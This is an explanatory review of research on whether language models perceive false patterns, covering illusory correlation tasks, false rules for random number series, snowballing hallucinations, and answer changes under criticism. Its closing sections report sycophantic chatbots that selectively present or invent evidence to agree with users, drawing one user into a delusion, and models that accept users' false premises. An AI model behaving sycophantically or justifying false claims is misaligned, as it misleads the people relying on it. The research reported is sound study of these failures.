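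| Version | Answers when it should | Answers when it should not | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 68% | 30% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Parts favouring answers amplified | 79% | 42% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Parts favouring abstention amplified | 59% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Separate classifier makes the choice | 87% | 25% | 1.8 | −0.2 |

These figures are rough because they use averages over ten models and three sets of questions. Even so, amplification clearly moved the criterion and left sensitivity almost unchanged.

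The unmodified models in Nguyen and colleagues' study had a nearly neutral criterion, and wrongly abstained slightly more often than they wrongly answered. Most of their false answers therefore reflect limited sensitivity, although Nguyen and colleagues describe the models as overcommitting, with abstention signals that are too late and too weak. A lax criterion better describes models like o4-mini, which rarely abstained on SimpleQA and was usually wrong.

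The last row of the table suggests that part of the sensitivity problem comes from how the models use their own information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the activity of the parts they had identified, and it made the choice much more accurately than the models themselves. (Its 25% false alarm rate follows from its overall accuracy of 81%, assuming half the questions were answerable.) Ferrando and colleagues found similar unused information in a Gemma model. A feature associated with undisclosed facts (as in "the cause of the fire remains under investigation") separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 among questions the model had chosen to answer.

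A classifier can also predict whether an answer will be right by recognising difficult questions, without any information about what the model has learned. Kazei checked for this by comparing predictions from a model's internal activity with predictions from the question alone. On the same set of factual questions, internal activity improved predictions by about 4 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B and 25 in Llama 3.2 3B. The internal activity of some models therefore seems to contain much more information about their reliability than that of others. Llama's post-training may explain the difference, since its developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently but wrongly.

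The criterion can also change while the model's knowledge stays the same. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, although it answered correctly without the role. Kazei did the reverse with Qwen, steering it from refusing towards answering, but most of the refusals became wrong answers rather than revealing facts the model had withheld.

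Compliance could be a cause of a lax criterion rather than an alternative to it, because a model trying to satisfy the user might accept weaker evidence. If so, the same neurons should also affect requests where missing facts are not the problem. The increase in harmful replies supports this, although none of these experiments measures whether the model is trying to satisfy the user.

### Which of these resembles apophenia?

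A lax criterion is the easiest parallel to draw with apophenia, but it is a weak one. Paranormal believers in Müller and Hartmann's experiment also raised more false alarms, yet any system that has to answer "yes" or "no" on uncertain evidence, such as a smoke detector, has a criterion. Compliance is further from apophenia, because people can say "yes" to please an experimenter without seeing any pattern.

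The Karpathy error is closer to apophenia. Karpathy and the ImageNet paper are both associated with deep learning, and the model credited him with writing it. Similarly, people in Chapman's experiment overestimated how often *bacon* was paired with *eggs*. In both cases, an existing association was treated as evidence of a specific link. The guess that an unknown man plays pickleball relies much less on association, because the model can connect him only with the word "sport".

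But Chapman's participants had just seen the word pairs, and their estimates went against what they had seen. The model had no list of Karpathy's papers in front of it, so it was filling a gap in its knowledge rather than misreading evidence. A closer test of apophenia would give a model the complete records of two unrelated things and ask whether they are connected.

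## Do language models find patterns in random data?

Carro and colleagues generated 1,000 complete records of this kind, each a null-contingency list of 20 to 100 patients. Three models rated the medicine in each list from 0 to 100, as people do in such experiments. The models rarely gave the correct rating, which was 0.

| Model | Average rating | Ratings of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
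| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The prompt required the model to reply with only a number, so it had to compare two recovery rates without writing down any counts.

A rating slightly above 0 is defensible. In one list of 32 patients, 13 of the 26 who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not. Six untreated patients are too few to establish that the medicine is useless. If a learner started out thinking every recovery rate equally likely, measured effectiveness in percentage points of extra recovery and counted any harmful effect as 0, its average estimate after reading this list would be about 8. Uncertainty could therefore explain a rating of 8, but it could hardly explain a rating of 76.

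*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) mentions another defence, which is that people who see an effect without its supposed cause may assume something else produced it in those cases. A doctor could suppose the untreated patients had milder symptoms, though nothing in the lists supports that.

Ratings of 50 are hard to interpret. The prompt defined 50 as "quite effective", but 50 is also the middle of the scale, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers. A model that chose 50 because it is the midpoint would not be judging the evidence at all. In the list of 32 patients, 50 is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. A model that answered with that percentage would be ignoring the untreated patients, much as people do in the illusion of causality.

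The study had no lists in which the medicine worked or did harm, so it cannot measure how well the models distinguish those cases from a medicine that does nothing. GPT-4o mini might have given 75 to an excellent medicine too. The study also had no human participants, and Carro and colleagues considered the published human results too different in method for a fair comparison. The study showed that the models gave wrong answers, but not that they were more prone to the illusion than people.

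### Preferring the group with more evidence

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Peihua Mai and colleagues gave three tasks to nine models and recruited about 100 people for each task. They collected about 100 answers from each model.

The first task kept the numbers from Hamilton and Gifford's experiment on illusory correlation but described animals, such as a squirrel who shared his winter nuts with a turtle. Group A again had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and group B had 9 good and 4 bad. Participants then chose which group they would like a new teammate from. In the second task, participants were given 24 statements about one company and 12 about another, two thirds of them positive for each, and were asked which company's shares to buy. In the third, they rated how connected two events were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a great deal).

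| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the company with fewer statements | Connectedness of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
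| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

Mai and colleagues treat 50% as the unbiased result in the first two tasks, because the proportions of good and bad are equal. They conclude that models generally show a stronger illusion than people, whose result of 46% did not differ significantly from 50%.

But preferring the larger group may not be an illusion, since a cautious learner who starts out neutral would also prefer it. Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, makes this argument with a formula called Laplace's Rule of Succession. If *k* of *n* observed acts are good, and every rate of good behaviour was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the group's true rate is:

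(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The formula gives 19/28, or 67.9%, for group A and 10/15, or 66.7%, for group B, so a learner who follows it should choose group A. Costello checked the formula with a simulation that picked a rate at random, drew a sample from it, and repeated this 10,000 times. For samples with the same count, the average of the underlying rates matched the formula.

The rule applies only when someone uses a sample to judge a wider population, as when choosing an unfamiliar teammate. It also assumes the learner knows nothing else. Someone who expects animals in stories to behave well might start as if they had already seen eight good acts and two bad ones from each group. Their estimates would be 72.2% for group A and 73.9% for group B, so they should choose the *smaller* group.

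Comparing models and people on this task is also difficult because people and GPT-3.5 could have nearly the same beliefs about the two groups and differ only in how they turn beliefs into choices. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that group A behaves better is only 52% or 53%. Someone who always picks the likelier option will choose group A every time, while someone who picks each option as often as it is likely to be right will choose group B 47% or 48% of the time, which is close to the human result. In addition, a hundred answers from one model are more like one person answering a hundred times than a hundred people answering once.

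### When the smaller group is better

Mai and colleagues varied the numbers for four of the models, which tests the Bayesian defence better. In one version, both groups had 13 statements and the same proportion of good acts. The models then chose the group that had originally been the minority between 37% and 52% of the time, so the group names and stories explain little of the original preference. The next table compares the original task with two other versions.

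| Model | Original (18 good, 8 bad against 9 good, 4 bad): chose larger group | Larger group slightly worse (16 good, 8 bad against 9 good, 4 bad): chose larger group | Equal sizes (7 good, 6 bad against 9 good, 4 bad): chose better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 78% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83% | 72% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 68% | 65% | 61% |

In the second version, 67% of the larger group's acts are good, compared with 69% of the smaller group's. Laplace's rule gives 65.4% and 66.7%, so the learner should now switch to the smaller group, but the models didn't.

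The defence can still work if the learner has a stronger prior. Suppose the learner starts as if they had already seen *a* good acts and *a* bad ones from each group. The larger group then has the higher estimate whenever *a* is above about 2.7. With five of each, for example, the estimates are 61.8% for the larger group and 60.9% for the smaller. That prior is not unreasonable for someone who knows nothing about the animals.

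The results of the third version are much harder to reconcile with this defence. With the same prior, the better group's estimate is nearly 9 points higher than the other's, while in the original task the larger group's estimate is only 3 points higher. A learner whose preference depends on the size of this gap should therefore choose more consistently in the third version. All four models chose less consistently, although the difference for Llama was small. For the gap to be larger in the original task than in the third version, the learner would have to start as if it had already seen more than 52 good acts and 52 bad ones from each group, which is several times the evidence in the task.

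A simpler explanation is that the models respond to the amount of favourable evidence and give too little weight to proportions. The larger group has nine more good acts than the smaller group in the original task and seven more in the second version. In the third version, the better group has only two more. GPT-4o's and Qwen's preferences weaken in that order, but GPT-5.2's and Llama's do not follow it exactly. Mai and colleagues also conclude that models treat the amount of evidence as a measure of its strength.

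People did not take these altered versions, but other experiments suggest that they make a similar mistake. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) discusses a case in which the larger group has 12 good acts and 6 bad ones, and the smaller has 6 good acts and no bad ones. Laplace's rule gives 65% for the larger group and 87.5% for the smaller, yet people in experiments of this type have tended to rate the larger group higher. *Normative accounts of illusory correlations* (Bott, Kellen and Klauer, 2021) therefore rejects Costello's explanation and proposes a learner who uses only the totals, as in a pseudocontingency.

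In the original animal task, such a learner would know that there were 26 statements about group A and 13 about group B, and that 27 acts were good and 12 bad. Group B could have committed from 0 to 12 of the bad acts. Of these 13 possibilities, eight make group A better, four make group B better, and one makes them equal. In the version where the larger group behaved slightly worse, eight possibilities still make the larger group better and five make the smaller group better. If the possibilities are equally likely, the learner should prefer the larger group both times.

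The learner reasons correctly from the totals but ignores who did what. That makes sense for people who cannot remember 39 statements. Costello also uses forgetting to explain why people's estimates in Hamilton and Gifford's experiment differed by ten percentage points when his rule predicts about one. His simulation came close to the human figures when it discarded 80% of the statements at random. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for a language model, which has the whole list in its input, though it may not use all of it.

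### Suspicious coincidences

The third task used two of Whitson and Galinsky's scenarios. In one, an office administrator notices a jump in emails between the boss and a coworker, and the next day doesn't get a promotion. In the other, the families of three construction-company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and later all three companies sharply raise their prices.

Mai and colleagues think the evidence supports a rating of 4, labelled "uncertain" on the scale. This is debatable, since three competitors might well meet before fixing prices. The difference between the people's average of 4.34 and the models' 5.37 is therefore more informative than the distance of either from 4. Eight new scenarios gave similar results in the four models tested, with averages from 4.5 to 6.2. In most of these scenarios, someone talks privately with a decision-maker shortly before a decision goes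 against the participant.

Other versions included evidence for or against a connection. In one, records showed that the coworker had influenced the promotion committee. In another, the promotion decision came before the emails.

| Model | Evidence against | Ambiguous | Evidence for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
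| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

All four models ranked the versions correctly, so they were sensitive to differences in the evidence. But GPT-5.2 rated a suspicious coincidence only 0.7 points below a documented connection. It seems more likely that the model gave high ratings too readily than that it failed to tell weak evidence from strong. No people rated the additional versions, so it is unclear whether people distinguish suspicion from proof more sharply or just give lower ratings to everything.

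### Features and steering

To investigate the causes, Mai and colleagues looked at the features active in three of the smaller models, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and the DeepSeek model. They compared ordinary prompts with prompts that included a reminder. In the animal task, the reminder was to compare proportions and ignore totals. In the coincidence task, it was to consider alternative explanations and acknowledge uncertainty.

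With the reminder, features for bad behaviour became 9% to 17% more active in the animal task. In the coincidence task, features for analysis became more active and features for story details became less active. Mai and colleagues suggest that the models usually base their overall impression on frequent good acts or the surface of a story, and that the reminder makes them rely less on these.

The evidence for this is limited. Before the reminder, features for good behaviour were more than twice as active in total as those for bad behaviour, but the text contains 27 good acts and 12 bad ones, a ratio of 2.25. A model that gave every act equal weight might show similar activity. The reminder also mentions negative statements and alternative explanations, and the measurements cover the whole prompt, so the reminder's own words may have activated the relevant features. A placeholder of similar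 length had smaller or less consistent effects, which rules out length as the main cause, but the reminder's wording could still explain the effects.

The researchers next steered the models using the ten features that the reminder had changed most. Afterwards, the DeepSeek model chose the smaller group 57% of the time, up from 28%, and Gemma 32%, up from 11%. Their average ratings of the coincidences fell to 3.80 and 4.04. For Llama, the researchers also ran controls:

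| Change to Llama 3 8B | Chose the smaller group | Connectedness of events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 5.94 |
| Ten selected features | 35% | 4.48 |
| Ten random features | 29% | 5.31 |
| Random direction | 15% | 5.88 |
| Selected features, reversed | 19% | 5.98 |

Steering with random features produced two thirds as much change as steering with the selected features in the animal task, and over 40% as much in the coincidence task. Reversing the selected features should have strengthened the bias if they controlled it, but it had almost no effect on the bias and made many more answers unusable. The choice of features seems to matter somewhat, but the experiment does not establish that these features cause the bias. A result near 50% is also ambiguous, because a model that ignored the statements and chose at random would get the same score.

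### Finding a rule or supplying one on request

A model may name a pattern only because somebody asked for one. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues, 2025) tested this with number series. The title refers to the "idols of the tribe", Francis Bacon's 1620 term for errors common to all people, including the tendency to assume the world has more order than it does.

In one experiment, five models were shown the first five numbers of each of 724 series and told to explain "the regularity" in one sentence. Some series followed a simple rule, some followed a simple rule except for one number that was off by 1, and 100 consisted of random numbers from 1 to 99. OpenAI's o3 judged the answers. For the random series, it accepted answers that gave a rule fitting all five numbers or described the series as random.

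Simple arithmetic shows that many answers did not fit the numbers given. For the sequence 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3's rule was to reverse the digits of each number and then alternately add and subtract 29. This gives the second number, since 45 + 29 is 74, but not the third, since 47 − 29 is 18, not 24.

In a second version, the prompt added that the model could call the series random if it found no significant regularity. These are the results for the 100 random series:

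| Model | Accepted, original prompt | Said "random", original prompt | Accepted, "random" allowed | Said "random", "random" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 5% | 83% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 28% | 94% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 14% | 97% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 17% | 30% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 0% | 86% | 86% |
| Average | 26.8% | 12.8% | 78.0% | 75.8% |

Adding one sentence reduced the average share of false rules from 73% to 22%. The models' success on regular series stayed the same or rose slightly, so the added sentence did not make them overlook clear rules. Four of the five models could evidently tell most random series from regular ones, but they usually gave a rule when the question implied that one existed. Van Prooijen and colleagues found with coin tosses that instructions affect people too.

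The extra sentence also led o4-mini to dismiss nearly regular series as random. No model did this with the original prompt, but with the new one o4-mini did it for 59% of series such as 4, 8, 11, 16, 22, where the gaps would grow steadily if the second number were 7. The success rates don't reflect this drawback because Ishikawa and colleagues counted these answers as successes, on the grounds that the series has no exact rule. But someone looking for a weak pattern in noisy data would miss it if they relied on such an answer. At least part of the improvement therefore came from a stricter criterion for what counts as a pattern.

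Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave false rules for 70% of the random series, so pressure to answer cannot explain every error. It also cannot easily explain the results of the other two studies, because the medicine scale included 0 and the connectedness scale included "uncertain". The animal task did force a choice, but that does not explain why the models favoured the larger group.

Ishikawa and colleagues infer that o3 generated false patterns even when it recognised them as incorrect. When o3 judged its own 100 explanations of random series, it accepted the 28 that simply said "random" but only 24 of the 72 that proposed a rule. However, the judging prompt told o3 how each series had been generated, which it did not know when it proposed the rules. The result shows that o3 could find many of its errors when asked to check, but not that it had recognised them when it first answered.

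The false rules also differ from apophenia. People who see a system in coin tosses are usually responding to something real, such as six heads in a row, and their mistake is to think it means something. The closest equivalent among the models' answers is one that the study counted as a success. In the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 correctly noticed that the first, third and fifth numbers fall by 27 each time and that the fourth is 24 more than the second, but this pattern is a coincidence. The rule for 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 is false, which makes it closer to ordinary model confabulation. Rules that fitted made up about 14% of answers to random series under the original prompt, and about 2% once the models could answer "random".

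### Copied from human text or produced afresh?

Models learn from text by people who see patterns in noise, so they might repeat human illusions without forming any of their own. Carro and colleagues examined this possibility in an earlier, 2024 version of their study, which included a task closer to everyday writing. The three models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between air quality in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. When the models played a journalist, 35% of GPT-4o mini's headlines claimed or suggested that one thing caused the other, as did 29% of Gemini's and 17.5% of Claude's. An earlier analysis found such exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people.

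Carro and colleagues suggest that models do about as badly as people on tasks where human text already contains the error, and worse on unfamiliar tasks such as the patient lists. The comparison is rough because the press releases described real research rather than absurd correlations, and the patient lists had no human baseline. Still, it is reasonable to hypothesize that the headlines reflect journalists' habits.

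The patient lists offer a better test because some of the medicines and diseases were invented, so no text in the training data recommends "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn". The models' ratings were no lower for invented names than for paracetamol, which really does reduce fever, and if anything were slightly higher. If the models were repeating what they had read about particular treatments, their ratings for the invented names should have been lower.

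This result makes it less likely that models are copying beliefs about specific medicines, but they could still have learned a more general habit from text. Writers who name a medicine and a disease together usually do so because the medicine is supposed to help. Number puzzles nearly always have a solution, and stories seldom mention a rival's private conversation with the boss unless it matters. A model could learn from such text to expect a connection, and then find false ones in cases that no one has written about.

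Carro and colleagues also tested the models on superstitions. They asked how likely an outcome was given its supposed cause, such as seven years of bad luck after breaking a mirror, and supplied two testimonies that pointed to other explanations. The average ratings were 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude and 14 for Gemini, each lower than the model's rating of the useless medicines. The two questions differ too much for a precise comparison. Simply repeating popular beliefs would not produce this result, though human text also contains many warnings about superstition and none about Glimber.

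Imitation may still affect how strongly a model shows the bias. In Mai and colleagues' study, models told to act as a child showed stronger pattern perception in all three tasks than models told to act as an elderly person. None of the three studies compared base models with their post-trained versions on the same tasks, a comparison that would show whether the bias was already present after pretraining.

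### Do newer models do better?

Newer models were not consistently better across the three studies. GPT-5.2 was less biased than GPT-3.5 when choosing between companies, but it rated suspicious coincidences as much more connected than GPT-3.5 did. Models that reason before answering did better on random numbers. Under the original prompt, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave acceptable answers to 31% to 52% of the random series, compared with 8% for GPT-4.1 and none for Llama 3.3.

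Asking for step-by-step reasoning also reduced the average bias in Mai and colleagues' experiments, but not to the human level. The newest model in any of the three studies is OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Carro and colleagues tested only models from 2024, and Ishikawa and colleagues tested none from after April 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, and an assistant that counts the cases with a short program could avoid the errors about proportions, though it would still have to decide whether a suspicious coincidence means anything.

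## Do language models defend a false story once they have begun it?

People who believe a conspiracy theory often keep adding to it to protect it from contrary evidence. Language models also add false claims to support earlier ones, but for a different reason, and they often drop the story when someone objects.

Conspiracy reasoning overvalues coherence among facts, which Wojtowicz and DeDeo call co-explanation in their formula. In the factory example, the inspector's resignation, the camera failure and the reporter's move all happened, but the plot that connects them is false.

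Next-word prediction favors words that fit the preceding text. Suppose a model has written that a factory closed after a chemical leak, when there was no leak. In the training text, such a sentence is often followed by the name of the chemical and the number of workers injured, so the model may well invent both, producing a coherent but false story.

A language model that invents a fact to protect an earlier false claim can look like a conspiracy believer who claims that the owners bribed an inquiry. But the believer is responding to evidence against the plot, while the model can invent a fact just by continuing from its previous sentence.

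### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered that it was not, and gave as its reason that 13 × 745 = 9677 (the product is 9685). When they asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, the model correctly answered no.

The researchers wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, which asked whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 answered 17% correctly and ChatGPT 40%, and both justified every wrong answer. The researchers then asked each model, in a new conversation, about the false claims in its justifications. GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%.

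Since all these claims were false, a model that always said "no" would have scored 100%. A habit of saying "no" probably doesn't explain GPT-4's result, because the model had wrongly answered "yes" to most of the original questions about senators and flights.

Zhang and colleagues give a simpler explanation. The models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token, too little to find the factors of a large number, so the first word was often a guess. Once the model had written "no", a factorisation was the natural way to continue.

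Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors about senators and reduced the error rate to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a false claim that it could recognise as false when asked about it separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for the same effect in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In a model about 13 times larger, the ratio was 1.71.

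The larger model was still more accurate. After a true claim, the chance that the next one was false was 74% in the smallest model and 29% in the larger one. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance of a false claim after another false claim, which is about 80% in the smallest model and 50% in the larger one. The smallest model's ratio could not have exceeded 1.35, because a 74% chance can rise only to 100%. The odds ratio has no such ceiling and still rises from about 1.4 to 2.4, so errors do seem to cluster more in the larger model.

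Errors can cluster without one causing the next. For example, a model that lacks information about someone's education may get both the university and the degree wrong. Chakrabarti repeated the comparison using only answers that mixed true and false claims. This helps to rule out differences between subjects as the explanation, but not differences between parts of the same subject.

### What reasoning models have changed

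In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make more errors after seeing their own earlier mistakes. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They also altered the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong.

Models that answered immediately made more mistakes on the hundredth turn when the history contained more errors. Larger models had the same problem. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

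Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may train models to reach the right answer instead of simply continuing the text. The reasoning models also worked through each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped the other models too, which supports the second explanation.

The results are less reassuring on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong draft solution and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. The table shows accuracy on 13 difficult problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition.

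| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67% | 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52% | 19% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy, and none on some other problem sets. Most of the weaker models did substantially worse even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. In a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, their new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft.

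The drafts came from a few of the open models, so most models were not working from their own. Cheng and colleagues compare the effect to anchoring, in which a number or idea keeps influencing people after they learn it is wrong. When they had GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revise its own answers, its accuracy gradually fell, whereas a majority vote among independent answers improved it.

Errors can also build up inside a model's reasoning. *FoE* (2026) describes models that reuse a wrong value or assumption, then make "fake corrections" that change the wording but keep the error. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, but ordinary models recovered more often on LogiQA2, a test of logic. A model that reasons before answering doesn't have to justify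 a hasty "yes" or "no", but it can still build on a mistake in its reasoning.

### Sticking to an answer and giving it up

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models stick to their answers. They asked a model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The prompt with the advice either showed the model its first answer or hid it.

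The table shows how often Gemma 3 12B, the study's main model, changed its answer. The figure for blank advice with the answer hidden is calculated from the averages.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85% | 39% |
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreeing | close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

Seeing its first answer made the model less likely to change it and more confident in it, although the answer contained no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model, so seeing an answer was not enough to cause it.

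The model wasn't simply copying, either. In a version where it had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 75% of these planted answers but only 9% of its own, which were correct.

The model also gave too much weight to disagreement. With its first answer hidden, its confidence changed on average 2.58 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident in one latitude, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks the other. Its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, and it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it about 37% confident, and it would switch.

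The model gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with its first answer, while advice that agreed changed its confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount. Conspiracy believers tend to do the reverse, dismissing evidence against the plot and accepting evidence for it. When the model could see its first answer, its tendency to keep that answer largely offset its oversensitivity to disagreement, leaving it slightly overconfident.

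Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential. That would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that amplifying certain neurons made models abandon correct answers when a user expressed doubt. But a purely sycophantic model should overreact to agreement too. Kumaran and colleagues' study used older models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, and had no human participants. People might accept an adviser's correction about a latitude more readily than a challenge to a belief that matters to them.

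### Going along with someone else's story

Users can also introduce the false claim. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and programming questions with false information added. It classified each response by whether the model accepted the falsehood, worked around it or corrected it.

| Model | Accepted | Worked around | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 55% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 43% | 12% |
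| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 60% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39% | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33% | 28% | 39% |

Within the Qwen and Llama 3.1 families, larger models corrected more falsehoods. GPT-5.2 rarely corrected them, but its responses averaged 45 tokens, which left little room for a correction.

*PHRBench* also concludes that stronger models are more vulnerable, because false information lowered their accuracy by more percentage points. These larger drops partly reflect the stronger models' higher starting accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B lost 8 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 4, but each lost about 15% or 16% of its original accuracy. GPT-5.2 lost 27% of its original accuracy, so it seems to have been more vulnerable than either.

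In *MM-Snowball* (2026), an attacker asks a model why an object that isn't in an image is running, refers to the object as "it" in the next question, and then asks the model to reason about causes or comparisons. Models tended to stay consistent with the conversation instead of the image, and drew conclusions that followed logically from the false assumption that the object was there.

### Repeating a conspiracy theory or inventing one

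Bates and colleagues asked six models to make passages sound more journalistic. The passages were 50 excerpts from conspiracy articles in their CONSPIRED dataset and 50 claims on similar subjects that fact-checkers had refuted. On average, the models complied without objection for 40.3% of the conspiracy excerpts and 19.7% of the refuted claims.

Bates and colleagues argue that safety training teaches models to recognise particular false claims but not conspiratorial reasoning. However, the excerpts were 80 to 120 words long and the claims were single sentences, so length or style might explain some of the difference in rejection rates. The claims may also have been more familiar from training data. Length can't be the whole explanation, because models reacted differently to the same texts. DeepSeek rejected 2% of the excerpts and 48% of the claims, while Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 44% of the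 excerpts and 48% of the claims.

A model could recognise conspiratorial reasoning and still agree to rewrite it. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude at identifying the traits in the *Conspiracy Theory Handbook*, but it rejected only 6% of the excerpts. It rejected 10% of the entire dataset. Rejection was associated with only two traits, assuming bad motives and treating evidence against the plot as part of it.

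A model can rewrite a text without accepting it, as human editors do. The test shows even less about whether models invent conspiracy theories. A model can repeat a known theory because it occurs in the training text, and Bates and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Levy, Saxon and Wang that found pretrained models doing this. To invent a theory, a model would have to explain events by a plot that nobody had suggested.

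Mai and colleagues' coincidence task comes closer to testing whether models invent false stories, but its question suggested a possible connection. A better test would describe fictional events, ask an open question about what happened, and count how often the model proposed a conspiracy. Miani and colleagues' story of a missing eight-year-old skier, written for human participants, would suit this well.

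### How a user and a chatbot can reinforce a delusion

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) describe his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, and offer a mathematical model of how such beliefs could develop.

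In their main example, a user is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The truth is that they are safe. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 70% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot looks up two news items. Each has a 40% chance of being alarming, though the chance would be 60% if vaccines were dangerous.
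3. The chatbot reports one item. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever better supports the user's stated opinion, or makes one up.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

An alarming item multiplies the user's odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and a reassuring item divides them by 1.5. She starts at even odds, so to become 99% sure, she needs to hear 12 more alarming items than reassuring ones, since 1.5¹² is about 130. With an impartial chatbot, 60% of the items are reassuring, and she has less than a 1% chance of ever becoming that sure.

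Now suppose the chatbot is always sycophantic but never lies. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can report an alarming item whenever at least one of the two is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. If she says that they are safe, it reports an alarming item only when both are, or 16% of the time. When her belief in danger is *p*, the chance of an alarming report is therefore:

0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*

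At *p* = 0.5, this is 40%, the same as with an impartial chatbot. But once *p* exceeds about 0.71, alarming reports become more common than reassuring ones and tend to push her belief higher. She reaches that point once she has seen three more alarming items than reassuring ones. By the same calculation, she has about a 15% chance of eventually becoming 99% sure of something false, although the chatbot has told her only true things.

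Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy. When the chatbot could make things up and always agreed with the user, half of the simulated users became 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous. Restricting the chatbot to true items misled fewer users, but still some. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. When the chatbot could invent items, warned users were still at increased risk if 10% to 50% of its responses were sycophantic, but more frequent sycophancy was easier to detect. Warned users were misled more often by selectively presented true items than by invented ones, probably because the selection was harder to notice.

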